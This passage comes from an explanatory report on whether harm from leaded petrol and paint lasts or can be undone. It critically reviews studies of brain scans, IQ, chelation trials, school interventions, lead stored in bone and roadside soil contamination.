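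The pattern fits an injury to a developing brain reasonably well. The cortical surface and hippocampus keep growing throughout childhood, when the Dunedin children were breathing lead. Cortical thickness peaks by about age two, so lead had less time to affect its growth. But Reuben and colleagues also suggest that 45 may be too early to see thinning and white matter damage, which usually come later in life. Repeated scans could distinguish between these explanations, because a single scan cannot show whether a small hippocampus failed to grow or has shrunk.

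Scans of other groups gave similar results. The review *Exposure to Endocrine Disruptors in Early life and Neuroimaging Findings in Childhood* describes a study of 157 people from Cincinnati in which those with higher childhood blood lead had less grey matter at about 21. It also describes a study of 9,712 American children in which those from low-income families with a high risk of lead exposure had a smaller cortex. The second study is weaker evidence about lead because the researchers estimated the risk from the age of local housing and the local poverty rate, and poverty may affect the brain in other ways.

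Lead can also do lasting damage to adult brains. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead*, a 2011 review, describes a study of 536 former lead plant workers who had been away from the job for at least fifteen years. Those with more lead in their shinbones had more severe white matter lesions. A five-year follow-up of former workers found no association between past dose and further lesion growth.

### Memory in old age

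The Dunedin group is still too young for dementia, so evidence has to come from older people, such as Americans who lived through the years of leaded petrol. In *Historical Atmospheric Lead Concentrations (1960‐1974) and Memory Problems Half a Century Later*, Brown, Lombard and colleagues (2025) used monitoring station measurements from 1960 to 1974 to estimate the average lead in the air in each area of the United States. They then compared these averages with answers to a national survey about memory problems. Their two samples included 368,208 people surveyed from 2012 to 2017 and 276,476 surveyed from 2018 to 2021, all aged 65 and over and still living in the state where they were born.

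People in areas where the air had contained more than 0.4 micrograms of lead per cubic metre were more likely to report memory problems than people in the cleanest areas, with odds ratios between 1.17 and 1.22. If 10 per cent of people in the cleanest areas reported problems, an odds ratio of 1.2 would mean that just under 12 per cent did in the more polluted areas. *AAIC draws nearly 12,000 researchers and health care professionals* (2025), the Alzheimer's Association's account of the conference where the team presented the work, states that 17 to 22 per cent of people in the more polluted areas reported memory problems, which seems to be a misreading of the odds ratios.

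Samples this large can detect differences too small for a clinical study to find, and the result appeared in both samples. But the survey relied on people's own reports and did not test their memory. In the Dunedin study, friends and relatives noticed more memory and attention problems in 45-year-olds who had been exposed to more lead as children, although those people did not report more problems themselves. If older people also fail to notice their own decline, a self-report survey will underestimate the effect of lead. But people with depression or poor hearing may report memory problems unrelated to lead.

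Each person's exposure is also uncertain, because the map gives an average for the area where they live now, which may not be where they grew up. Areas with more lead in the air also tended to have more traffic and other pollution, but Brown and colleagues adjusted only for age, sex, ethnicity and education. The odds hardly rose between moderate and extreme exposure (1.21, 1.21 and 1.19 in the first sample). Most of the harm may happen at low doses, as with children's IQ, or the cleanest areas, which are probably more rural, may differ in some other way.

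The timing of the lead measurements also limits what they can show about childhood exposure. Someone aged 65 in 2017 was about eight in 1960, and most people in the first sample were older than that. The measurements therefore cover their school years, adolescence and early adulthood, not the years when the brain is usually thought most vulnerable. The earlier study of Americans who drank water from lead pipes in childhood addresses childhood exposure more directly, and it also found poorer cognition in old age.

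Recent work on exposure in adulthood has found smaller effects. Cockell, Bakulski and colleagues tested the memory of 2,379 older Californians for *Association between proximity to a lead‐releasing facility and cognition in diverse cohorts* (2026). They found scores were 0.05 standard deviations lower for every 5 kilometres closer people lived to a plant that released lead. They tested each person once, so they could not measure decline, and distance from a plant is only a rough measure of lead exposure. Brown and colleagues suggest that falling airborne lead may help explain why new cases of dementia have become less common in the United States among people of a given age. This is plausible, but their study did not test it.

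### Confounding, small losses and the limits of IQ

Ernhart's objection that family background distorts the pooled estimate has some force. Adjusting for the mother, the home and birth weight cut the slope in the pooled analysis by 42 per cent, from 4.66 to 2.70. Researchers measure the quality of a home imperfectly, so the adjusted figure probably still contains some confounding. For this reason, Koller, Levy and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children*, cited a warning against attributing IQ differences of 3 to 10 points to environmental exposure, although they accepted that one team had answered their criticism with additional analysis.

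Among studies of people, the Dunedin study gives the strongest evidence that poverty is not the main explanation for the link between lead and lower IQ. Adjusting for the mother's IQ and social class reduced the estimated loss at age 45 by only about 12 per cent, from 2.34 to 2.07 IQ points, and a clear association remained. The loss was also at least as large as the pooled curve predicts, which would be hard to explain if the pooled result were mostly due to poverty. Lanphear and colleagues also point to experiments with rodents and monkeys, in which researchers control the dose. None of the human studies randomly assigned lead, so each could still be wrong about the cause, but they would have to be wrong for different reasons.

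A loss of two IQ points is small for one person. A person's score can vary by about that much between two sittings of the same test, and Reuben and colleagues called the effects at age 38 small and wrote that nobody would seek treatment for them. Across a population, the same loss has a larger effect on the number of people with extreme scores. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70. If everyone lost 2 points, that share would rise by more than a third, to about 3.1 per cent, and considerably more people would need lifelong support.

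IQ is also a narrow measure, and it is not quite the same everywhere. The Yugoslav children in the pooled analysis averaged 74 because the researchers had removed culturally unfamiliar questions without replacing them. Lanphear and colleagues compared children only with others from the same site, which keeps a low average in one place from distorting the slope, but an IQ point may still not mean the same thing at every site. In the Dunedin study, more childhood lead was associated with lower-status work, a smaller hippocampus, and more memory and attention problems noticed by others, as well as lower IQ. None of these measures has shown people with more childhood lead catching up with the rest.

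## Whether the damage can be undone in an exposed person

People in the Dunedin study who had more lead in their blood as children had not caught up with their peers by middle age, but the study did not test any treatment. Since the 1950s, doctors have used drugs that remove lead from the body, and many American children with high blood lead have had other help at home or at school. Such help might prevent further harm, repair the harm already done or make up for it, and researchers usually find it hard to tell which.

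### A drug that lowered blood lead

Succimer is an oral drug that binds lead in the blood so that the body can excrete it. Older drugs of this type, called chelators, greatly reduced deaths among children with severe brain illness from lead poisoning, according to the review *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese*. That illness is now rare in rich countries. By the 1990s, it was still unclear whether a chelator would also help children who did not seem ill but had enough lead in their blood to lose IQ points.

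The Treatment of Lead-Exposed Children trial tested whether the damage from lead can be undone. Researchers in Baltimore, Cincinnati, Newark and Philadelphia enrolled 780 children aged 12 to 33 months who lived in deteriorating inner-city housing and had blood lead between 20 and 44 µg/dL. They randomly assigned 396 children to the drug succimer and 384 to a placebo, as *The Effect of Chelation on Blood Pressure in Lead-Exposed Children* reports. Neither the families nor the researchers knew who was taking the drug. Each course lasted 26 days, and about three-fifths of the succimer group took the maximum of three courses.

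Rogan, Dietrich and colleagues (2001) reported the three-year results in *The effect of chelation therapy with succimer on neuropsychological development in children*. During the first six months, the succimer group's blood lead averaged 4.5 µg/dL lower than the placebo group's (95 per cent confidence interval 3.7 to 5.3). At three years, the succimer group's average IQ was 1 point lower. Parents in that group rated their children's behaviour slightly worse, and the children did slightly better on a set of tests for problems that interfere with learning. None of these three-year differences was statistically significant. The second follow-up, *Effect of chelation therapy on the neuropsychological and behavioral development* (2004), also found no benefit for thinking, behaviour or movement in the 647 children still in the trial at age seven.

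The treatment lowered blood lead levels, but that does not necessarily raise IQ scores if the IQ loss comes from damage lead did earlier, while the brain was forming its connections.

The trial provides limited evidence on whether the damage can be undone, because succimer did not lower blood lead by much. On the pooled curve for children's IQ, a child with 20 to 44 µg/dL scores about 6 to 8 points below a similar child with 2.4 µg/dL. Succimer's reduction of 4.5 µg/dL would restore only 0.3 to 0.7 points, even if IQ followed current blood lead exactly. A trial of 780 children has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it could not have detected such a small gain, though it can rule out a gain of much more than 1 point. The trial is therefore good evidence that succimer left most of the loss in place, but weak evidence about what would happen if a drug removed nearly all the lead.

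The effect on blood lead was also temporary, lasting about six months according to the 2004 follow-up and about ten months according to *IQ and Blood Lead from 2 to 7 Years of Age*, a later paper on the same children. Lead stored in bone can return to the blood after treatment ends. The trial tested only succimer, although Rogan and colleagues wrote that it was as effective as any chelator then available. The trial also did not include children with blood lead above 45 µg/dL, for whom US health officials recommend chelation.

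Before treatment began, every family in the trial had work done at home to reduce lead hazards, and every child took daily multivitamins. The trial therefore measured what succimer adds to a safer home. Its most important limit is that it could not show whether the safer home had helped, because no group went without one.

Of two other randomized trials, one reduced lead hazards in homes and the other gave children biscuits fortified with iron and a chelator. Neither found a statistically significant improvement in later thinking or behaviour, according to Klemick, Shadbegian and colleagues (2025) in *Does Special Education in Elementary and Middle School Mitigate the Effects*, a working paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

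Experiments on rats have been more encouraging. *Succimer Chelation Improves Learning, Attention, and Arousal Regulation in Lead-Exposed Rats* (Stangle, Smith and colleagues, 2006) found that the chelating drug succimer improved learning and attention in rats exposed to lead early in life. Washam (2007), in *Another Look at Succimer*, described this as probably the first evidence that chelation can relieve cognitive deficits caused by lead. But succimer also caused lasting cognitive impairment in rats that had never been exposed. Washam notes that many American doctors were giving chelators to children whose lead levels were below those at which treatment is recommended. The drug can help these children less, so its own harm matters more.

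### Children who qualified for help in Charlotte

Billings and Schnepel (2018) were much more hopeful, concluding in *Life after Lead* that the harms associated with early exposure "can largely be reversed by intervention".

In Charlotte, North Carolina, a child qualified for help after two consecutive blood lead tests at 10 µg/dL or above. In a 2017 draft of their paper, Billings and Schnepel compared 119 children who qualified with 182 whose first test was high enough but whose second, within six months, fell between 5 and 9 µg/dL. All were born between 1990 and 1997. Families who qualified got advice on nutrition and on avoiding lead at home, the offer of a home inspection, and referrals to lead paint removal services and a federal food programme. Children above 20 µg/dL also had a compulsory home inspection and a medical and developmental assessment.

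The researchers then linked the blood tests to school and arrest records. They combined suspensions, absences, crimes reported by schools, and arrests between ages 16 and 18 into one index. A second index combined maths and reading scores with whether a child had repeated a grade. The effects below are adjusted for family and neighbourhood background, and the intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the draft.

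| Outcome | Average among children who missed out | Effect of qualifying for help | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour index (standard deviations) | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Days suspended, grades 6–10 | 17.7 | −5.9 | −11.2 to −0.6 |
| Days absent, grades 6–10 | 45.7 | −9.8 | −18.2 to −1.4 |
| Ever arrested at 16–18 | 18% | −7 percentage points | −16 to +1 |
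| Education index (standard deviations) | −0.05 | +0.12 | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| Reading score, grades 6–8 (standard deviations) | −0.50 | +0.22 | +0.02 to +0.42 |

The effects on behaviour are large for such modest help. The effects on schoolwork are weaker, and the interval for the education index just includes zero. Nobody tested the children's IQ. Test scores depend on attendance, teaching and effort as well as IQ, and a teenager can stay out of trouble because a parent became more watchful. The Charlotte results therefore do not contradict the lasting IQ deficit in Dunedin.

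The comparison also can't support a claim as strong as "largely reversed." Billings and Schnepel base that claim on finding no statistically significant difference between the children who qualified for help and children with less than 5 µg/dL. With only 119 children in the first group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The children who missed out were not an exact match either. Their first tests averaged 12.1 µg/dL, compared with 17.9 for the children who qualified. Children with more lead would be expected to do worse, so this difference should make the benefits look smaller, and the two groups were similar in their mothers' education, birth weight and neighbourhood. But when the researchers compared only children with the same first test result, the estimated benefits shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Too few children tested close to the 10 µg/dL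 cutoff to reliably compare those just above it with those just below.

The referral threshold is also in doubt. Klemick and colleagues state that North Carolina referred only children at 15 µg/dL or above until late 1999, by which time most of the Charlotte children had probably been tested. Billings and Schnepel put the threshold at 10 throughout, after talking to local health workers. Their data partly support this, because children with two tests above 10 were far more likely than the others to have a third within 100 days. The clearest benefits, though, were among children above 20 µg/dL, who qualified under either threshold.

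It is also unclear how the help worked. Billings and Schnepel had no record of which families accepted it. They estimated that only about 7 per cent of the homes had lead paint removed through the city's main programme, and they could not separate the effect of less lead from the effect of better care in early childhood. The children were about two years old when tested, so they were still in a sensitive period of development. Some of the benefit may have come from preventing further damage, because parents learned to keep paint dust away from the child. Preventing that damage would help the child, but it would not mean that the child had recovered from earlier exposure.

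This possibility could explain why the results in Charlotte and the succimer trial differed. Every family in the trial had help with lead at home, whereas in Charlotte only one of the two groups qualified for help. The trial of lead reduction in homes counts somewhat against this explanation, because it found no significant improvement in thinking or behaviour. General care may have mattered more than help with lead, but there is too little evidence to tell.

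Billings and Schnepel put the average cost of the intervention at $5,288 per child. Over two-thirds of that was for case management, which they assumed two-fifths of children would receive. Removing lead paint cost about $7,300 per home, but it added only $533 to the average because few homes had it done. If every home had needed it, the average would have been about $12,000. They estimated the benefit at $9,666 or more per child, using a figure from a review of preschool programmes with similar effects rather than earnings in Charlotte. The intervention could therefore pay for itself as delivered, but perhaps not if every home needed lead removal.

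### Extra teaching for exposed children

Help that starts later can also raise exposed children's test scores. Klemick and colleagues used records for 662,014 North Carolina pupils, of whom 21,762 entered special education between the fourth and eighth grades (about ages nine to fourteen). They compared each pupil's scores before and after entry with those of pupils who entered later. Special education raised scores by an average of 3.7 percentile points in maths and 5.0 in reading. The gains were about half as large when the comparison also included pupils who never entered special education.

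The gains from special education did not clearly depend on a child's early blood lead level, up to the study's limit of 9 µg/dL. Earlier work on similar pupils found that a level of 9 µg/dL lowered scores by 1.5 to 2.5 percentile points on average, and by perhaps twice that among the weakest pupils. Klemick and colleagues therefore concluded that special education can cancel the average academic deficit from lead. They wrote that "persistence, however, does not necessarily imply permanence" and presented their results as evidence against the common claim that lead damage is irreversible.

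That conclusion goes beyond the result. Special education raised scores by about the same amount for pupils with almost no lead in their blood, so if an exposed and an unexposed pupil both receive it, the gap between them remains. Good teaching can make up for an injury without healing it, as glasses make up for a misshapen eye. Whether the injury is healed or only compensated for may not matter much to the pupil, provided the teaching is available. It costs about $150,000 per pupil over a school career, by the paper's estimate.

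Results from New York also suggest that the benefit of early intervention, a programme of therapy and teaching for very young children with developmental problems, is not specific to lead. Education Week (2022) describes a study of more than 11,000 children with raised blood lead before age three, over 2,700 of whom had received early intervention. In third grade, those 2,700 scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.10 higher in reading than similar children who had not taken part, according to Klemick and colleagues. *Early Intervention Developmental Programming and Childhood Academic Outcomes* (Stingone, McVeigh and Lednyak, 2026) covers 13,022 children who had used the programme, whatever their lead exposure. Those who had received services before age three did better in English in third grade.

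All these studies are of children, but the Americans with the largest estimated losses are now in their fifties and early sixties, too old for early intervention or special education.

### Injuries that heal and injuries that last

Some injuries from pollution heal once the exposure ends. Fine particles, which are specks of soot and other matter small enough to reach deep into the lungs, raise the risk of death from heart and lung disease. The Harvard Six Cities study followed adults in six American communities from the 1970s. In 2006 its researchers reported that death rates had fallen most where the air had improved most. Each drop of 10 micrograms per cubic metre in fine particles was associated with a death rate about a quarter lower, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers followed the same people throughout, so population turnover cannot explain the result.

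Children's lungs can also benefit from cleaner air. Edward Avol and colleagues reported in 2001 on 110 children who had moved away from the southern California communities where they were first tested. Lung function grew faster in children who had moved to places with less particle pollution than in those who had moved to places with more, but this does not show that the first group caught up completely. Later groups of children in southern California grew up in cleaner air and had better lung function, but they were different children, so their results don't show whether damaged lungs can heal.

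The London smog of December 1952 was over in five days but seems to have left a more lasting injury. Prashant Bharadwaj and colleagues (2016) used surveys in which older people recalled their childhood health. Those exposed to the smog in their first year of life were about 20 percentage points more likely to report childhood asthma (95% confidence interval 3 to 36). The estimate for adult asthma was about 10 points, but its interval included zero. This is reasonable evidence that the asthma outlasted the smog by years, but weak evidence that it lasted into adulthood.

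Timing explains part of the difference between these cases. The children who moved away from polluted air were still growing, so their lungs had time to benefit. The London infants breathed the smog when their airways were at an early stage of development. A drug given later may be unable to undo the damage lead does while a young child's brain is selecting its connections. The timing of help also matters, and in North Carolina the pupils who entered special education earliest gained the most.

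Recovery also depends on whether the pollutant changed the body's structure or only disturbed how it works. Fine particles can inflame the lungs and make blood clot more easily, but both effects can subside within days or weeks of cleaner air. Tissue that failed to grow is much harder to replace. The smaller hippocampus and cortical surface in the Dunedin scans, if lead caused them, would be injuries of this kind.

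A pollutant that stays in the body can keep doing harm after the surroundings are clean. Lead is the clearest example, because bone stores it for decades and a short course of a chelator removes only part of it.

Cleaner surroundings may lower the risk of a disease without curing it in someone who already has it. A person who has a heart attack on a polluted day keeps the scar on the heart muscle, though cleaner air may make a second attack less likely. An existing skin cancer still needs treatment even if the ozone layer recovers.

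## Lead stored in bone

Most of the lead that remains in the body after a short course of succimer is in bone, which holds about 95 per cent of an adult's lead.

### Why lead collects in bone

Bone gets its hardness from hydroxyapatite, a crystal of calcium and phosphate. Lead binds tightly to phosphate and can take calcium's place in the crystal, according to *Toxicokinetics, Susceptible Populations, Biomarkers, Chemical Interactions*, a draft chapter from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry. As new bone forms, it therefore takes in some of the lead in the blood. The body also dissolves and rebuilds old bone throughout life, which returns lead to the blood.

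Bones and teeth take up only roughly 7 per cent of the lead that enters the body, but it builds up there because it leaves so slowly. Jackson, Cromer and Panneerselvamm (2010), in *Association between Bone Turnover, Micronutrient Intake, and Blood Lead Levels*, write that people excrete about 92 per cent of the lead, and that bones and teeth take up about 90 per cent of the rest. The half-life of lead, the time it takes for half to leave, is between a week and two years in blood and, by ATSDR's estimate, one or two decades in bone. Autopsies published in 1975 found 94 per cent of adults' lead in their bones, compared with 73 per cent of children's. Men in their sixties could have 200 milligrams or more in the skeleton, while children under sixteen had about 8 milligrams.

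Children's bones grow and rebuild quickly, so lead enters and leaves them quickly. ATSDR concludes that most of the lead a person takes in early in life does not stay in bone permanently. Someone who was three in 1971 may have little of that year's lead left today, even if the damage to the brain has lasted. The lead in older people's bones probably comes more from their teens and adult years than from early childhood.

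### Measuring lead in living bone

Researchers measure bone lead in living people by X-ray fluorescence. They place a small radioactive cadmium source next to the shin or kneecap for about half an hour. Its photons have just enough energy to knock an innermost electron out of a lead atom. Another electron drops into the gap, and the atom gives off an X-ray with an energy characteristic of lead. A detector counts these X-rays, and the researchers convert the count into micrograms of lead per gram of bone mineral (µg/g). The radiation dose is less than an adult gets from ten minutes of natural background, according to *Association between Bone Lead Concentration and Aggression in Youth from a Sub-Cohort*.

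Bone lead measurements are imprecise at the levels most people have now. *Low‐Level Cumulative Lead and Resistant Hypertension* discarded shin readings only if their uncertainty was above 10 µg/g, which was the median reading among the American nurses in *Cumulative Lead Exposure and Age at Menopause in the Nurses' Health Study* (Eum, Weisskopf and colleagues, 2014). A person with very little lead can get a negative result because the calculation subtracts a background signal. Researchers keep the negative results, since dropping them would raise the group's average. One reading therefore gives little information about a person with low exposure, but the average of several hundred can be quite accurate.

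### How long the lead stays

The half-life of lead in bone depends mainly on the type of bone. Spongy bone, common in the pelvis, ribs and kneecap, rebuilds itself faster than dense bone, which forms the shafts of the shin and thigh bones. *Blood Lead Levels Among Pregnant Women* (Miranda, Edwards and colleagues, 2010) gives half-lives of 3 to 5 years for spongy bone and about 30 years for dense bone. It also describes a third compartment, the soft membrane around the bone, which releases lead readily and is plentiful in growing infants.

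If the half-life is h years, the share of lead left after t years is

2^(−t ÷ h)

If lead in dense bone has a half-life of 30 years, about 35 per cent of the lead that was there in 1980 would remain in 2025.

Other estimates of how quickly bone loses lead are quite different. *Toxicokinetics of bone lead* (1991) puts turnover at 2 per cent a year in dense bone and 8 per cent in the spine. *Impact of Occupational Exposure on Lead Levels in Women* (Popovic, McNeill and colleagues, 2005) cites a half-life of 27 years for lead in the shinbones of healthy men. Wilker, Korrick and colleagues measured bone lead in 554 older American men up to four times over eleven years and found that lead in the shin fell by 1.4 per cent a year (*Longitudinal changes in bone lead levels*).

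| Bone | Estimate | Source | Share left after 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spongy bone | half-life 3–5 years | Miranda and colleagues | less than 0.3% |
| Spine | 8% a year | *Toxicokinetics of bone lead* | 2% |
| All bone | half-life 10–20 years | ATSDR | 4–21% |
| Shin, men | half-life 27 years | Popovic and colleagues | 31% |
| Dense bone | half-life 30 years | Miranda and colleagues | 35% |
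| Dense bone | 2% a year | *Toxicokinetics of bone lead* | 40% |
| Shin, older men | 1.4% a year | Wilker and colleagues | 53% |

The last figure is probably too high, because the men were still taking in a little lead during the study, which partly replaced the lead leaving their shins. The lead in their kneecaps fell by 5.1 per cent a year for the first 4.6 years and then hardly changed. Lead from dense bone may have been travelling through the blood into the spongy bone of the kneecaps and replacing the lead lost there.

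The half-life also varies with age and dose. *Longitudinal changes in bone lead concentration* reports on 539 people who had worked with lead, 327 of whom researchers had also measured five years earlier. The half-life was shorter in workers under 40 than in older ones, and shin lead tended to fall more in workers who started with more of it. Eum and colleagues expect half-lives to be shorter in women, who lose bone faster than men in later life. So 30 years is a reasonable figure for dense bone in a middle-aged man but may be fairly inaccurate for other people.

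### Two sources of lead in blood

A simple model adds together the lead that current intake and bone each contribute to an adult's blood:

blood lead = a + s × B

Here a is the blood lead from current intake alone, B is the lead in dense bone, and s is the blood lead that each µg/g of bone lead adds.

Popovic and colleagues estimated a and s from 1994 tests of 108 women who had worked at an Idaho lead smelter that closed in 1982. Before menopause, a was 2.2 µg/dL and s was 0.067. After menopause, a was 2.5 µg/dL and s was 0.132, so the same amount of lead in bone added about twice as much to the blood. In groups of men, s was between 0.12 and 0.17. The team found no significant link between bone and blood lead in 99 women who had never worked with lead, so the model is less certain for ordinary exposures.

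Suppose that in 1980 a man had 20 µg/g of lead in his shin and took in enough lead from air and food to give him a blood lead of 10 µg/dL. If s is 0.13, his bone added another 2.6 µg/dL, about a fifth of the total of 12.6. By 2025 his shin has about 7 µg/g and adds 0.9 µg/dL. If current intake adds only 0.5 µg/dL, his blood lead is 1.4 µg/dL. That is almost 90 per cent lower than in 1980, but about two-thirds of it comes from bone and so from past exposure.

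There is some direct evidence for a share this large. Lead from different ores has different proportions of its isotopes, so researchers can compare the isotopes in a person's bones and blood to estimate how much of the blood lead came from bone. ATSDR describes a study that did this for five adults and found that 40 to 70 per cent of their blood lead came from bone. In people who have left jobs with heavy exposure, bone can keep blood lead up for years, with a half-life of 5 to 19 years according to *Toxicokinetics of bone lead*.

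### Pregnancy and breastfeeding

A fetus needs calcium to build its skeleton, and some of it comes from the mother's bones, along with any lead stored there. Isotope studies of pregnant women found that 10 to 88 per cent of the lead in their blood came from bone, as did about 80 per cent of the lead in the umbilical cord. During breastfeeding, the share from bone rises to 70–90 per cent, according to earlier work cited in *Relationship between lead exposure and different types of hypertension* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Calcium supplements can reduce bone loss in pregnancy.

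Lead stored in a woman's bones before a ban can reach children she conceives after it. Miranda and colleagues measured blood lead in 864 women who joined a study between 2005 and 2008 and gave birth in Durham, North Carolina. Women aged 40 to 44 had 7.7 times the odds of being in a higher blood lead category than women aged 25 to 29 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 16.9). The age of a woman's house made no difference. The team concluded that most of the lead came from past exposure, and that fetuses would remain at risk for decades even if every source of lead disappeared immediately.

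The result for age is convincing, although the oldest group had only 29 women. These women were born in the 1960s, so they had breathed more lead when young and had also reached an age when bone loss begins. The study cannot separate these two explanations. The evidence against an effect of current exposure is weaker. The team also modeled lead risk in each home, and the odds ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.18 to 4.29, which is too wide to rule out an important effect.

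Most of the doses in Durham were small. About 77 per cent of the women had less than 1 µg/dL, and only two had 5 or more. The evidence for IQ losses at such low levels is weak, so lead from their mothers' bones probably had little or no effect on most of these children's IQ. The risk is higher if the mother worked with lead or grew up in a country that banned leaded petrol late. Girls born in Algeria just before leaded petrol sales ended in 2021 could have children into the 2060s, although most of the lead from their early childhood should have left their bones by then.

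### Menopause and old age

Women lose bone quickly after menopause because their oestrogen falls. *Prospective Study of Blood and Tibia Lead in Women Undergoing Surgical Menopause* (Berkowitz, Wolff and colleagues, 2004) followed 91 women in New York who had their ovaries removed, which brings on menopause at once. Their median blood lead before or just after surgery was 2.5 µg/dL. Six months later it had risen by a median of 0.4 µg/dL, or 0.7 in women not taking oestrogen. Blood lead did not change significantly over the following year, and neither did the lead in their shins.

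Berkowitz and colleagues concluded that menopause does not release much lead from dense bone, but their study may understate the total release. Nearly 80 per cent of the women were taking oestrogen, which slows bone loss. About 40 per cent had their first blood test up to 29 days after surgery, when some lead might already have left the bone. The team also did not measure spongy bone, which holds more lead per gram and responds more to the loss of oestrogen.

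Jackson and colleagues found an effect of similar size in a national survey of American women. They compared blood lead with a urine marker of bone breakdown in 2,671 women tested between 1999 and 2002. After menopause, the third of women with the most bone breakdown had 34 per cent more lead in their blood than the third with the least. Before menopause, the difference was 10 per cent. The women's average was only 1.44 µg/dL, so 34 per cent is about 0.5 µg/dL. Osteoporosis, long periods in bed and severe weight loss also release lead from bone.

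Lead may cause earlier menopause. Eum and colleagues found that, among 434 nurses, the third with the most lead in their shins reached menopause 1.2 years earlier on average than the third with the least (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1). But they found no such link with lead in the kneecap or blood, and most of the women had their bone lead measured years after menopause, so it is hard to be sure that the lead came first.

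### Blood pressure, heart disease and early death

The effect of this stored lead on the heart is less clear. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues pooled studies of lead and hypertension (high blood pressure) and found that higher blood lead was associated with hypertension (odds ratio 1.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.42), but bone lead was not (odds ratio 1.01, 0.98 to 1.05). Taken at face value, this suggests that lead circulating now matters for blood pressure and past exposure does not.

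The bone result is weak evidence for that, because it rests on seven estimates from four studies. Five are for women who were pregnant or had just given birth, and only two are for older adults, who have the most stored lead. Both estimates for older adults show a higher risk, with odds ratios of 1.019 and 1.16, although the second could be due to chance. The paper doesn't give units. If the 1.019 is for each extra µg/g of lead in bone, which seems likely, 10 extra µg/g would raise the odds by about a fifth.

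The result for blood has problems too. Of its 34 estimates, 18 come from one analysis of American survey data that divided the same people by sex, by age and by kidney function, so the pooled result includes them several times. Yang and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Part of the lead in an older person's blood has come out of bone, so blood lead and bone lead aren't really rival explanations.

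Earlier meta-analyses that Yang and colleagues cite found smaller effects. Each doubling of blood lead was associated with a 1.0 mmHg higher systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading), and each extra 10 µg/g of lead in the shin with a 4 per cent higher risk of hypertension. American adults' average blood lead has halved nearly four times since the late 1970s. If the association is causal and reversible, that fall would have lowered systolic pressure by about 4 mmHg, including in people who lived through the years of higher exposure. In the example above, the lead still coming out of the man's bones would keep his pressure about 1.5 mmHg higher, which is very little for one person.

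A study of deaths found a far larger effect. Marc Weisskopf and colleagues followed 868 older American men for an average of 8.9 years, during which 241 died, according to HealthDay's *Higher Bone Lead Levels Linked to Higher Mortality*. The third with the most lead in their kneecaps died at 2.5 times the rate of the third with the least, and died of cardiovascular disease at 5.6 times the rate. A blood pressure difference of a few mmHg cannot explain these ratios. Lead might damage the heart in other ways, but confounding may also be inflating the ratios. Among the nurses, heavy smokers had about a third more lead in their shins than women who had never smoked, and adjusting for smoking rarely removes all of its effect.

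The risk estimates could also be too low, because the men were 67 on average when researchers measured their bones, and lead may already have killed some of the most exposed. *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* reports that men in the same cohort who never had the measurement had been slightly less healthy about ten years earlier, and more of them smoked. Old lead seems likely to shorten some lives through heart disease, but the true increase in risk is probably well below the ratios for kneecap lead.

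## Lead left in roadside and city soil

Lead in soil can still reach children born decades after a ban, while the lead in a person's bones is a hazard only until that person dies.

### Where the exhaust lead went

Engines released most of the lead in petrol through the exhaust as fine particles. In *Seasonality and Children's Blood Lead Levels*, Laidlaw, Mielke and colleagues (2005) estimated that American petrol contained 5 to 6 million tonnes of lead up to 1986, and that 4 to 5 million tonnes of it ended up in the country's environment. About 10,000 tonnes settled in New Orleans, according to Mielke, Gonzales and Powell (2019) in *Curtailing Lead Aerosols*.

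The larger particles landed close to the road. *Soil lead, zinc, and copper in two urban forests* reports measurements of woodland soil beside highways. In the top 2.5 centimetres at one site, the curve that fitted the measurements was

c = 340 − 74.6 × ln(x)

where c is the lead in milligrams per kilogram of soil (mg/kg, the same as parts per million) and x is the distance from the road in metres. This gives 258 mg/kg at 3 metres, 168 at 10 metres and 86 at 30 metres. Distance accounts for only 30 per cent of the variation, and wind is one reason for the rest. The prevailing wind there blows from the northwest, and soil on the southeast side of the road had more lead. On a flat, treeless plain in southern France, the wind carried lead up to 500 metres.

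Lead falls similarly with distance from other roads. Near Poznań in Poland, median lead in surface soil fell from 108 mg/kg at the road's edge to 39.9 mg/kg a short distance away, according to *Environmental factors affecting soil metals near outlet roads in Poznań, Poland*. *Monitoring and assessment of cadmium, lead, zinc and copper concentrations* reports 77 mg/kg of lead 6 metres from a road that had been in use for fifty years, and 20 mg/kg at 125 metres.

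Paint is the other large source of lead in city soil, since American manufacturers used about as much lead in paint as in petrol. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an early study of Baltimore that found the most contaminated soil around inner-city buildings. Most of these were unpainted brick, so paint could not explain the pattern. In Durham, North Carolina, however, *Urban-Soil Pedogenesis Drives Contrasting Legacies of Lead from Paint and Gasoline* (Wade, Richter and colleagues, 2021) reports the highest concentrations within a metre of the foundations of houses built before 1978, when lead paint was still on sale. A yard's soil often contains lead from both paint and petrol.

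### How long it stays

Lead from human activity attaches to carbonates, iron and manganese compounds, and organic matter in the soil, and collects on the finest, clay-sized grains. Rain therefore washes little of it deeper, and almost all stays in the top 20 centimetres. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an estimated half-life of about 700 years for lead in surface soil. At that rate, 96 per cent of the lead present in 1980 would still have been there in 2025.

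Lead levels measured at the surface have fallen much faster. Street-side soil in Durham had 2,850 mg/kg of lead in 1976 and 245 mg/kg about 45 years later, according to Duke University's *Leaded Soil*, though the samples may not come from the same spots. Science Societies' *The Legacy of Lead in City Soils* lists construction, excavation, landscaping, mulching and erosion as possible reasons. Worms and other soil animals also mix the surface with cleaner soil below. These processes mostly bury, dilute or move the lead, so levels can fall quickly in the layer that children touch while the soil as a whole loses lead slowly.

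### From soil to child

Small children get soil on their hands and then put their hands in their mouths. They do this indoors too, because soil becomes part of house dust. A national survey by Sowers, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *United States house dust Pb concentrations*, found that soil, paint and the age of the house all influence the lead in dust. A simple formula gives the dose:

lead absorbed per day = concentration in soil × soil swallowed per day × fraction absorbed

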